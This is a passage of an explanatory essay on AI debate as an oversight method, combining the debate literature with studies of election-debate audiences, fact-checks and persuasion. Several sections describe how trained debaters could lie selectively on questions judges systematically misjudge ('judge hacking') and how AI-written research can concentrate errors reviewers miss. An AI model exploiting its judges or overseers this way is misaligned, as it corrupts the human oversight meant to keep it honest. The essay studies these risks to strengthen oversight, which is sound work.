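# What research on audience persuasion implies for AI debate as an oversight method

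## What is AI debate, and why does it depend on how people judge arguments?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. The winner receives a reward and the loser a penalty, so over many debates both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

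AI debate addresses scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Developers train AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as people can recognise a good output. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Training on their approval then rewards code that looks right. In a debate, a second system as capable as the first is rewarded for showing the judge where the code breaks.

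Computer scientists also use "debate" for a technique in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote to improve their answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes that technique from debate before a judge, which is the only kind relevant here.

### The protocol

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
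2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. But experimenters usually assign one correct answer and one wrong one, so they can count how often the correct side wins. Irving and colleagues did this in their own first experiment, reasoning that if an honest debater beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well enough would end up honest. After training, the system can skip the debate and just give its opening answer, because it has learned which answers survive attack.

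"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The debaters don't need to list the beaches, prices and flight times. If both can foresee which lines of argument would win, the one they play out is evidence about all the others, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two professionals is stronger by watching them play one game of Go.

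### The premise and the mathematics behind it

AI debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar must keep a false story consistent under questioning from an opponent who knows the subject equally well, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can see. Where the claim holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

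They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a simple algorithm H, one whose running time grows only moderately with the size of its input. Working alone, H can answer the easy problems that make up the class P. If somebody hands H a proposed solution to check, it can settle the problems in NP, where finding a solution may be very hard but checking one is easy. Now add an opponent. Alice makes a statement x, Bob makes a reply y, and Alice wins only if her statement survives every reply Bob could give:

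∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further exchange adds another "there is a move such that for every reply" to the condition for winning. If the number of rounds can grow moderately with the size of the question, perfect play before this weak judge settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

Debate can let a judge check a claim that would take too much work to verify directly. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below about a trillion, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too. Bob picks a false half, Alice splits it again, and after about forty rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge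 can test for primality. Because Bob can expose any false total this way, Alice is safe only if she starts with the true count.

A weak judge can reach correct answers to problems far beyond its own powers if two strong opponents reduce the dispute to something it can check. The theorem shows that a suitable judge *can be chosen* for any problem in the class. That judge is an algorithm that fits the problem, makes no mistakes on the final step, and has no prior opinion about the answer. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy, and note that people may depart from it through belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. OpenAI's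 announcement of the idea, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury and concedes that "humans might simply be poor judges".

Judges can fall short even when they aren't biased. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled a judge who weighs evidence correctly but will consider only a limited number of pieces. They argue that even in this simple game, debaters can have reasons to confuse the judge or stall.

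Theorists have since worked mostly on the debaters' side, replacing unlimited computing power with realistic limits, and have changed the judge's role less. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) keeps the intuition that debaters zoom in on flaws until a human can judge the remaining piece directly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep a research system honest. One of their main assumptions is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough, which they expect to be among the hardest parts to secure.

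### Consultancy, the usual comparison

A judge who does well in a debate might have done as well by talking to one knowledgeable adviser. To test this, researchers compare debate with consultancy, a baseline introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who is assigned one of two answers to defend, the wrong one half the time. In that paper's version, the consultant may write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge gets the same amount of material either way.

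In consultancy, a coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right answer, so a judge who always trusts the consultant, or never does, is right half the time. To score higher, the judge has to tell good advice from bad without hearing an opponent. Michael and colleagues intend this as a worst case of RLHF, in which people also face a single system whose answers they cannot verify. An ordinary assistant is probably right more than half the time, so consultancy exaggerates the danger of relying on one system, but comparing it with debate isolates what an opponent adds.

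### What a verdict pays

Suppose a win pays 1 and a loss costs 1, the two ends of the scale that Kovařík and Carey use in their model. Let q be the probability that the judge picks the honest side. The honest debater's average reward is then

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

and the liar's is the same number with the sign reversed. At q = 0.8, honesty earns 0.6 per debate. At q = 0.5 it earns nothing, and training has no reason to prefer it. At q = 0.4 honesty loses 0.2 per debate, so the same training process that was meant to produce truthful systems produces liars. Everything turns on whether q exceeds one half.

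The cause of the judge's mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose a judge sometimes gets tired and, in a random share e of debates, records the opposite of the verdict the arguments deserved. The honest debater's average reward then falls from 2q − 1 to (2q − 1)(1 − 2e). With q = 0.8 and e = 0.2, it falls from 0.6 to 0.36. Training needs more debates to detect this smaller advantage, but honesty keeps its advantage as long as e is below one half. Buhl and colleagues rely on this when they write that random errors should average out during training.

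If a judge's errors are systematic, training can reward lying even when the judge usually picks the honest side. Suppose a judge picks the honest side 90% of the time on three quarters of all questions but only 10% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the truth there sounds implausible. Overall q is 0.7, which looks safe, and a debater who is always honest earns 0.4 on average. But one who lies only on the second kind of question earns 0.8. Training will produce this second policy if it can, because the reward is the same whether or not a win is deserved.

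In a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, debaters trying to win found weaknesses in the judge. The judge, an image classifier, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing the pixels. One was honest and the other lied, and each committed to a digit in advance. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. Its mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers suspected this was because the rules let debaters reveal inked pixels but never blank ones.

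Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that the biases of human evaluators can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. A UK AISI post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, adds that a low error rate on the questions people normally meet offers little protection. Trained debaters partly decide which questions reach the judge, and they may steer towards unusual ones that people usually get wrong. The debate literature calls a trained debater's exploitation of such errors "judge hacking". *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same problem in AI-written research, where the pressure to pass review concentrates mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

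### Belief, winner and accuracy

Studies that provide evidence about q measure three different things that are easy to confuse. Change in belief is how far a person's opinion moves when they answer the same question before and after the arguments. Choice of a winner is the person's view of who did better. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer, so researchers can compute it only if they know that answer.

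A debate can move a judge's belief a long way towards the truth without changing the verdict. A judge who begins 90% sure of a false answer and ends 60% sure has moved thirty points, but still rules for the debater defending the false answer. A judge who drops from 55% to 45% has moved only ten points, but the verdict and the reward now go to the other debater. A study of persuasion would report the first debate as the greater success, even though only the second worked for training.

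A television viewer can likewise think that a politician won the debate and still not believe the politician's figures. To close this gap in AI debate, Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing. But they foresee a problem if Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one lesser point, and Alice shows that the lesser point was misleading. Under their rules, a single exposed flaw is enough for Alice to win, but a human judge may still be tempted to side with Bob.

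Belief change is an even weaker measure of accuracy when a question has no agreed answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose checkable scientific and technological questions for this reason. They note that a debate on a subjective question might change opinions without improving anyone's judgment, and so without giving a better training signal. Michael and colleagues measured both belief change and accuracy by asking judges for a probability in every round. Their questions concerned short stories that the judges had not read, and in 91% of debates the judge started between 45% and 55%. Such neutral judges are convenient for an experiment, but they leave open how debate affects a judge who starts with a firm opinion.

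### The call to test people first

Whether people judge arguments well enough for debate to work is a question about human psychology. In 2019, language models were too weak to hold the debates that would answer it, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge. This removes the machine learning and leaves a social science experiment that tests whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest.

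They insisted on the word "winning" because an experiment with debaters picked at random might find that honesty wins only because the liars were unpractised. People may also lie badly because they are reluctant to lie, or give themselves away by their tone of voice or the time they take to invent a story. An AI system might not have these handicaps. The experiment therefore needs skilled debaters, plausible false answers, and a judge who doesn't know the truth but can check some facts. The two authors admitted that experts who know a subject well enough to debate it are seldom trained liars.

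In one of their own informal trials, a debate on theoretical computer science, a layperson who had followed the whole exchange picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, on quantum computing, the judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges, including several who only read the transcript, identified the honest side. Two debates are very weak evidence, but they suggest that q depends on the format as well as on the person.

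Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the strengths and weaknesses people already have as judges. Judges who drop a bias once someone points it out would reach better answers than they could alone, while judges who welcome arguments for what they already think would train systems to supply more of them. There may be a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps, but Irving and Askell did not know whether people fall above or below it. They offered this as intuition and said the threshold could differ from one question to the next.

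Language models can now argue both sides of a debate fluently, so people no longer have to stand in for the debaters. It is still unclear whether a judge who cannot check the facts alone will reward truth or rhetorical skill when two skilled debaters disagree. UK AISI still draws on the 2019 paper for its list of open research problems. Decades of research on voters, viewers and jurors also bear on this question, although nobody designed that research with AI in mind.

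## Do viewers of televised debates respond to facts or to performance?

A televised election debate resembles AI debate in that two practised opponents argue before people who cannot check most of what they hear. Researchers have studied these audiences for decades. The broadest study, *How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2023), found that debates barely change how people vote. It combined surveys from 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017, with 253,000 observations. Its estimate of the effect of debates is based on 56 debates held before 31 of those elections, in seven countries.

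### Votes before and after 56 debates

On each day of the campaign, the surveys' interviewers asked a new group of people whom they intended to vote for. After the election, they asked the same people how they had voted. Le Pennec and Pons call a voter consistent if the two answers match. Of the voters interviewed sixty days before an election, 71% were consistent, compared with 88% of those interviewed on the last day. So at least 17% of voters made up their minds during those two months.

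To find out whether debates help voters settle on a candidate, Le Pennec and Pons ran an event study comparing people interviewed one to three days after a debate with people interviewed on the day itself, most of whom answered before the evening broadcast. If debates do help, those interviewed afterwards should be more likely to vote as they said they would. This consistency rises during a campaign anyway, but the debates took place between 5 and 44 days before the vote, so the researchers could separate the effect of a debate from the ordinary rise.

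Measuring consistency also solves a problem with older studies, which measured support for one candidate. Suppose one debate wins voters for the incumbent and another wins as many for the challenger. The average effect on support for incumbents is zero, although both debates mattered. Consistency would rise after both, because the voters who switched would now name the candidate they later voted for.

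In the three days after a debate, consistency was 0.7 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval excludes any rise above 0.5 points, which is 3% of the 17-point rise over the campaign. Le Pennec and Pons also found no clear effect in close races, in multiparty systems, after the first debate of a campaign, among young or less educated voters, or among people who said they had watched. No single debate stood out. Voters also did not become more settled in their beliefs about the candidates or about which issues mattered most.

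The confidence interval also extends down to about −1.9 points, so consistency could have fallen, as it would if a debate drew people to a candidate for a few days before they drifted back. There is weak evidence of this in the aggregate figures. After debates, the day-to-day movement in candidates' predicted vote shares was 1.4 points larger than usual, although this estimate was only marginally significant. Le Pennec and Pons also cite a laboratory experiment by Fridkin and colleagues on the last US presidential debate of 2004. Its 145 participants gave their opinions immediately, and the debate and the media analysis after it had large effects on how they rated the candidates. Le Pennec and Pons infer that the effects of debates fade quickly. This is less reassuring for AI debate, where the judge rules as soon as the arguments end, before such effects have time to fade.

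The researchers suggest that debates may have so little effect because voters expect candidates to be biased and discount what they say, because voters pay attention only to statements they already agree with, or because it is hard to change people's minds through television. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also come only from rich, well-established democracies, where voters have many other sources of information.

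### Debate screenings in Sierra Leone

Debates had a larger effect where voters had less information. *Debates* (Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster, 2020) reports a field experiment during Sierra Leone's 2012 parliamentary elections. Only one voter in four could name a single responsibility of a member of parliament. Close to 70% of adults were illiterate, and fewer than 10% owned a television. Most people voted for the party historically linked to their ethnic group.

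Search for Common Ground, a civil society organisation, hosted and filmed debates between the candidates in 14 constituencies. The researchers chose 112 of 224 polling centres at random. In the five weeks before the election, a mobile cinema visited the chosen centres and projected the local debate in public, usually onto the wall of the polling centre. Survey teams later questioned about 5,400 voters across all 224 centres.

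Voters learned a good deal from the screenings and still remembered it on election day. The share who knew roughly how much public money their member of parliament controlled rose from 3.4% to 17.4%. The share who could identify the top spending priority of the candidate from the SLPP, one of the two main parties, rose from 14% to 29%. Bidwell and colleagues found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations across 16 measures of political knowledge. A standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ.

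Some votes changed too. A panel of 25 experts from government and civil society watched the videos and scored the candidates' answers. In the official returns, the candidate the panel rated best gained 3.5 percentage points at the centres the cinema visited, from a base of about 62%. The exit poll put this gain at only 1.1 points, which could be chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Candidates also campaigned more in places with screenings, including through visits and gifts, which may account for some of the change.

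### Policy without personality, and personality without policy

A second experiment, in 40 other polling centres, tested which parts of a debate mattered. Researchers visited voters at home with a tablet and randomly assigned them to groups of about 400, each given different material. One group watched the full debate, about 45 minutes long. Another watched a five-minute clip of the candidates chatting about their families and hobbies, which showed their personalities but not their policies. A third listened to a radio-style report that summarised the candidates' policies and qualifications but included no recording of the debate.

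The table shows the effect of each on three outcomes, in standard deviations, compared with voters who received no political information. "Policy match" measures how closely voters' positions agreed with those of the candidate they voted for. "Vote for best debater" combines the choices of the expert panel and the screening audiences.

| Material | Political knowledge | Policy match | Vote for best debater |
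|---|---|---|---|
| Full debate | +0.135 | +0.080 | +0.058 |
| Personality clip | +0.042 | +0.007 | +0.004 |
| Policy report | +0.111 | −0.041 | −0.046 |

Voters learned almost as much from the policy report as from the debate, but the report did not move their votes toward candidates who shared their policy views or toward the better debater. The full debate made voters more likely to choose a candidate who shared their policy views, but neither of the shorter versions did. Bidwell and colleagues conclude that voters need information about both policy and personality before they will change their vote.

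The evidence for that conclusion is weaker for votes than for policy match. The debate's effect on votes is only marginally significant. Its advantage over the policy report is unlikely to be due to chance, but its advantage over the personality clip could easily be due to chance. The report also differed from the debate in more than its lack of personality. Bidwell and colleagues call it a "rather dry summary" and suggest that a livelier radio programme with a real debate might have come closer to the effect of the film. Perhaps voters act on facts more readily when they hear rival candidates present them side by side.

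The experiment gives better support to a narrower point: people can learn the relevant facts without changing their decision.

### How much the audience knows beforehand

Bidwell and colleagues use a standard model of learning to explain why debates should matter more where voters know less. Let β be how much better a voter expects one candidate to be than the other, and let s be the difference that the debate seems to show. After the debate, the voter's estimate is

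δs + (1 − δ)β, where δ = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_ε²)

Here σ_q² measures the voter's uncertainty before the debate, and σ_ε² measures how unreliable the debate is as a guide to the candidates' quality. A voter who starts out less certain gives the debate a larger weight δ.

Two voters can reason correctly about the same debate even if only one of them changes sides. Suppose both expect candidate A to be better by 2 points, the debate makes candidate B look better by 1, and σ_ε² = 1. A voter who knows little about the candidates, with σ_q² = 4, gives the debate a weight of 0.8 and ends up preferring B by 0.4. A voter who knows them well, with σ_q² = 0.25, gives it a weight of 0.2 and still prefers A by 1.4.

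The model also predicts a bigger shift when a debate contradicts expectations. In the one constituency where the audience thought the locally weaker party's candidate had won the debate, that candidate's vote rose by an estimated 19.1 points. But this estimate is very imprecise, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

Prior knowledge may therefore explain much of the difference between Sierra Leone and the richer countries. This explanation does not fully fit the larger study, in which Le Pennec and Pons found no effect even among young and less educated voters, whom campaigns influence most. But those voters still had access to far more political news than most people in rural Sierra Leone. Judges in many AI debate experiments are more like the Sierra Leonean voters, because they cannot see the evidence the debaters can.

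A voter who knows little is easier to teach but also easier to mislead. The model assumes that the debate is an unbiased, if noisy, guide to quality. If a candidate's looks or a burst of applause distorts s, the voter who relies most on the debate will make the largest mistake.

### Kennedy, Nixon and the radio audience

The best-known story about appearance in politics comes from the first televised US presidential debate, between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon on 26 September 1960. According to the story, radio listeners thought Nixon had won, while television viewers, who saw him looking gaunt and sweating, preferred Kennedy.

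The story rests mainly on a survey by Sindlinger & Company, a market research firm. Professor Buzzkill's *Image and the Nixon-Kennedy 1960 Election Debates*, a history podcast, reports that 49% of radio listeners thought Nixon had won and 21% chose Kennedy. Among television viewers, 30% chose Kennedy and 29% chose Nixon, so even in this survey Kennedy did not clearly win on television.

In a 1987 article, the communication scholars David Vancil and Sue Pendell found little support for the supposed disagreement between television viewers and radio listeners over the Kennedy-Nixon debate. Media Myth Alert's *Kennedy-Nixon debate myth certain to circulate anew* (2010) describes how they exposed serious flaws in both the surveys and the anecdotes behind it. They also objected to the usual explanation that appearance decided the result. The Hill quotes them as calling this inference a "classic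 post hoc fallacy", meaning that it treats something that came before Nixon's defeat as its cause.

Critics often point out that Sindlinger questioned only 282 radio listeners, but the small sample alone does not explain Nixon's 28-point lead. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the lead would be about nine points. The more serious problem is that people chose for themselves whether to watch or listen. An article on Oxford University Press's blog quotes the political scientist James Druckman's warning that radio listeners "may have been predisposed to favor Nixon over Kennedy". If so, they might have named Nixon the winner even if they had watched the debate on television.

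Druckman avoided this problem in a 2003 experiment by having new participants either watch the 1960 debate or listen to it. Seeing the pictures affected who they thought had won. This is much better evidence than the original survey because he decided who saw the pictures. But the participants were judging a debate from decades earlier, so the experiment does not show how viewers reacted in 1960.

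Viewers can learn something about a person from appearance and manner, so an effect of pictures is not necessarily an error. In Sierra Leone, voters who watched the five-minute personality clip learned as much about some of the candidates' characteristics, such as which one was better educated, as those who watched the whole debate. Appearance and manner are a poorer guide to whether a person's claims are true.

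### Other people's reactions

Viewers also respond to what other people seem to think. In *Social Influence on Political Judgments*, Fein, Goethals and Kugler (2007) ran four experiments on whether knowing others' reactions changes opinions of a debate. In two of them, some participants watched an intact debate, while others watched a version with either the candidates' one-liners or the audience's response to them removed. This design can separate the effect of a one-liner from the effect of hearing people laugh at it.

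Ronald Reagan delivered several famous jokes in his second debate with Walter Mondale in 1984. HuffPost's *When Professional Wrestling Meets Presidential Debate* reports that students who heard the audience respond were more impressed with Reagan than those who saw the same jokes without a response, so part of the jokes' success came from the audience.

Another experiment used segments of the same debate but replaced the studio audience with a graph. Participants watched in groups of 15 to 20 and used dials to record their opinions. They believed that a line on the screen showed the group's average, but the researchers had programmed it in advance. Groups gave higher performance ratings to whichever candidate the line favoured, Reagan or Mondale. In a further experiment, Fein and colleagues planted people among the students watching a debate.

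Fein explained in MPR News' *Can Americans live without political theater?* (2011) that loud audience reactions can suggest to viewers at home that there is "much more consensus about a particular point than there really is". Stewart and colleagues note in *Laughter and effective presidential leadership* that researchers have not studied the separate effects of laughter, applause and booing in depth, so it is not yet clear which reactions matter most.

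Students watching an old debate have no stake in who wins, so *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates* (Davis, Bowers and Memon, 2011) tested people watching a live one. Broadcasters had begun to show "the worm", a moving line that tracks the average opinion of a small group of undecided voters, typically only 20 to 30 people. On 29 April 2010, 150 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, watched the last debate of the British election campaign with a worm on the screen. They thought they were taking part in a study of memory.

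One of the researchers was in fact controlling the worm from an office. The students had been split at random between two lecture theatres, with 75 in each. In one theatre, the worm favoured Gordon Brown, the prime minister. In the other, it favoured Nick Clegg, the leader of the Liberal Democrats. It was biased against David Cameron, the Conservative leader, in both. Afterwards, the researchers asked the students who had won, leaving aside their party preferences:

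| Students' choice of winner | Worm favoured Brown | Worm favoured Clegg |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 47% | 9% |
| Clegg | 35% | 79% |
| Cameron | 13% | 4% |

The worm also affected whom the students wanted as prime minister and how they intended to vote. Only 13% were sure that somebody had manipulated it, and the pattern was the same among those who suspected nothing. Cameron did badly in both theatres, although larger polls of the public had judged him the winner. To check whether this was particular to the college, Davis and colleagues asked 61 other students who had seen the debate elsewhere. Their answers were spread much more evenly among the three leaders.

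The effect is very large, but each version of the worm appeared in only one room. Students could probably hear one another laugh or groan, so the reactions of those who believed the worm may have influenced the others. The study measured opinions immediately after the debate, and such effects may not last. The students' preferred prime minister before the debate predicted their choice of winner even better than the worm did. Of the 48 who preferred Clegg beforehand, 75% named Clegg as the winner, and of the 25 who preferred Brown, 60% named Brown.

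Viewers can reasonably take other people's reactions into account, since others may know something they don't about a difficult question. But it is a mistake to give a few dozen strangers so much weight, particularly when someone else controls what they appear to think. The influence also isn't always equally strong in both directions. Davis and colleagues describe an earlier study that added a similar line to clips from a German television talent show. A negative line made viewers rate the performance lower, but a positive line did not make them rate it higher than a neutral one did.

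Real opinion dials also provide some evidence that viewers value substance. Rita Kirk of Southern Methodist University (SMU), who ran focus groups for CNN, says in SMU's *When Your Political Opinion Isn't Yours Alone* that participants often turned their dials up when a candidate gave specific plans and down for obvious catchphrases and attacks. But a specific plan can rest on false figures, and a debater who learned that judges like detail could supply it whether or not it was true.

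According to the Niskanen Center's *How Presidential Debates Influence Voters* (2019), the political scientist Ethan Porter found that commentary after a debate changed viewers' opinions as much as the debate itself. Viewers of the rival channels Fox and MSNBC came away with quite different impressions, but not different enough to change whom they supported. This fits the null result of Le Pennec and Pons, since viewers can change their minds about a performance without changing their votes.

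### Influence without a correct answer

None of these studies can measure judge accuracy, because an election has no correct answer. The size of a debate's effect on the vote doesn't show whether voters who changed sides had learned something or been persuaded by a joke, or whether those who ignored the debate were stubborn or had already chosen well.

At most 57% of the students in the worm experiment could have been right about who won, whatever standard one uses to pick the winner. Both groups saw the same debate, so if any leader deserved to win, it was the same one for both groups. On average, 57% of the students were right if that leader was Clegg, 28% if it was Brown, and fewer than 9% if it was Cameron. But the experiment doesn't show how well they would have judged without a false signal on the screen.

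The Sierra Leone experiment comes closer to having an outside standard, since an expert panel scored the candidates' answers. The panel and the audiences agreed on the best performer in 10 of the 14 debates. But the experts were judging performance, and a candidate can perform well while making false claims. The knowledge questions had correct answers, though several tested whether voters knew what a candidate had said, not whether it was true. Fact-checkers, by contrast, assess whether individual statements are true.

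## Do fact-checks change what a debate audience believes and whom it prefers?

A fact-check is a verdict on a claim, published by someone outside the dispute. Fact-checks usually make people's beliefs more accurate, even when the claim came from a politician they support, but they rarely change whom people support. *Is Resistance Futile*, a review of research on resistance to knowledge, finds only limited evidence that more accurate beliefs lead to different preferences or behaviour. A judge in an AI debate might therefore accept that a debater said something false and still prefer that debater.

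### Two corrections of Donald Trump

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested corrections of two claims by Donald Trump (*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, 2019). In his speech to the Republican convention, Trump had described crime as rising, but FBI data showed that the rate of violent crime had roughly halved since 1991.

On 30 September, the researchers gave each participant one of five articles. A control group read about birdwatching. The other four articles reported Trump's claims. The first had no correction, the second included the FBI data, the third added a statement by Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting the data, and in the fourth Manafort also said that the FBI could not be trusted. The polling company Morning Consult supplied 1,203 participants, and Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for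 pay, supplied another 2,983.

Participants then rated the change in crime on a five-point scale, where 5 meant the largest increase. In the Morning Consult sample, Trump supporters averaged 4.17 if they read only his claims and 3.31 if they also read the FBI data. Manafort's statements reduced the correction's effect but did not eliminate it. The average was 3.62 when he denied the data and 3.65 when he also attacked the FBI. Clinton supporters also became more accurate.

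Trump supporters thought the article less accurate and less fair when it contained the fact-check, and their rating of the accuracy of federal crime statistics fell from 3.0 to 2.7 on a four-point scale. Yet their beliefs about crime moved closer to those statistics. Their opinion of Trump fell by 0.10 points in one sample and 0.21 in the other, on a five-point scale, and either drop could be due to chance. These results are consistent with a small loss of support, but not with one as large as the change in beliefs about crime, which was 0.86 points in one sample and 0.97 in the other.

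The other experiment used a live debate, the first between Trump and Hillary Clinton. The researchers surveyed 1,546 people and then told them to watch it. As soon as it ended, participants read Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A random half also read a correction, which said that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year. Participants then rated how unemployment had changed on a five-point scale. The correction lowered the ratings of Trump supporters by 0.54 points and those of Clinton supporters by 0.34. Five days later, the correction had no measurable effect on participants' opinion of Trump or on how they planned to vote.

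But Trump supporters who had read the correction were less inclined to say that he had won the debate. Nyhan and colleagues call this a slight decline. They describe the scale as having five points, but the averages only make sense on a scale from 0 to 1, where the drop would be from about 0.69 to 0.54. The result comes from the 527 people in the follow-up analysis, and the researchers had no time to preregister their analysis. Even so, it suggests that facts change who people think won more easily than whom they support.

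Trump had talked about companies leaving, while the correction was about unemployment. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checkers often address what listeners might infer rather than what the speaker literally said. A supporter could accept the figures without concluding that Trump had lied, so an unchanged opinion of him may be reasonable.

### How large the effects are and how long they last

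In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (2023), Coppock, Gross and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a larger scale. They ran eight experiments with 17,681 participants in the last two months of the 2020 US election, using 21 widely shared false claims and PolitiFact's fact-checks of them. For each claim, participants saw nothing, the claim alone, or the claim followed by the fact-check. They then said whether the claim was accurate and how sure they were, and the researchers combined the two answers into a score from 0 to 100.

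Seeing a false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points on average. Adding the fact-check lowered belief by 10.5 points, so people who saw both believed the claim about six points less than people who saw neither. A week later, 66% of the effect remained. After more than two weeks, 50% remained, although that estimate covers only six claims.

Earlier research mostly agrees that fact-checks make beliefs more accurate at first. Coppock and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis that found this effect by pooling 52 experimental treatments. They also cite tests in which corrections improved accuracy on more than 96% of 63 issues. Estimates of how long the effect lasts vary more. In *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024), 1,841 people in Britain rated a claim from the 2017 election that immigration from the EU hurts the National Health Service. A fact-check corrected their beliefs at first,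 but the effect had disappeared by the follow-up survey.

Supporters of both parties became more accurate in the 2020 experiments. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally to corrections of false claims that suited Republicans, but when the claim suited Democrats, Democrats changed their beliefs more than Republicans did, even though the correction went against their own side. Coppock and colleagues suggest that Republicans may have had more prior exposure to the claims that suited them, or that Democrats may have trusted PolitiFact more.

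The groups that changed their beliefs most also spent the longest reading the fact-checks. The researchers think this reflects attention more than reasoning ability. If so, making sure that judges read the whole exchange might be enough to improve verdicts in AI debate.

Coppock and colleagues also found that the fact-checks changed attitudes by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. But they measured attitudes toward the person a claim was about, not the person who made it. For example, after a post falsely accused the judge Amy Coney Barrett of homophobic remarks, they asked how people felt about Barrett. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a speaker loses support after making a false claim.

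### Learning the figures and keeping the conclusion

People can also accept a correction without giving up the conclusion that the false claim supported. In March 2017, a month before the French presidential election, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues surveyed 2,480 voters in five regions where the far right was strong (*Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, 2020). They used three statements by the far-right candidate, Marine Le Pen. In one, she said that 99% of the migrants in pictures she had seen were men, and that men who leave their families behind are coming for financial reasons, not fleeing persecution. According to the UN refugee agency, 58% of the people who crossed the Mediterranean in 2015 were men.

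The researchers randomly assigned the voters to four groups. One read nothing, one read Le Pen's statements, one read the statements followed by official figures, and one read only the figures. The table shows the results for the group that read nothing and the other groups' differences from it, in percentage points. Differences of 4 points or less could be due to chance.

| Outcome | Read nothing | Le Pen's statements | Statements and figures | Figures only |
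|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the share of men among refugees | 16% | −2 | +31 | +44 |
| Thought refugees came for economic reasons | 32% | +13 | +7 | +2 |
| Agreed with Le Pen on immigration | 53% | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Likely to vote for Le Pen | 37% | +5 | +5 | +3 |

Many voters learned the facts from the official figures, but Le Pen's statements raised support for her by about 5 points whether or not the figures followed. The voting results are less certain than the knowledge results because they are statistically significant only after the researchers adjust for how people voted in 2012.

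Barrera and colleagues think that any text about immigration, true or false, may have reminded voters of an issue they associated with Le Pen. The figures alone seem to have raised her support by about 5 points among voters who had overestimated unemployment among immigrants, even though that text never mentioned her. That estimate is only marginally significant. The explanation applies less to AI debate, where the judge answers a fixed question and doesn't vote on other issues.

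The result for refugees' motives is more worrying for AI debate. Le Pen used her figure about men as a premise for the conclusion that refugees came for economic reasons. Correcting the figures removed only about half of the effect her claims had on belief in that conclusion. Answers in an AI debate are usually conclusions too, so a judge can accept that a premise was false and still choose the answer that depended on it.

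Psychologists call this kind of persistence the continued influence effect. *Would I lie to you* notes that it is often stronger when researchers measure belief indirectly, for example with questions that require inference. *Does truth matter to voters* (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people read that police suspected Aboriginal Australians of a robbery, and then that police no longer did. Most remembered the correction, but when asked why the shopkeeper had found the robbers hard to understand, some still said that the robbers were speaking an Aboriginal language. An honest debater may therefore need to point out an error and also show the judge what follows from it.

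### When a correction costs the speaker support

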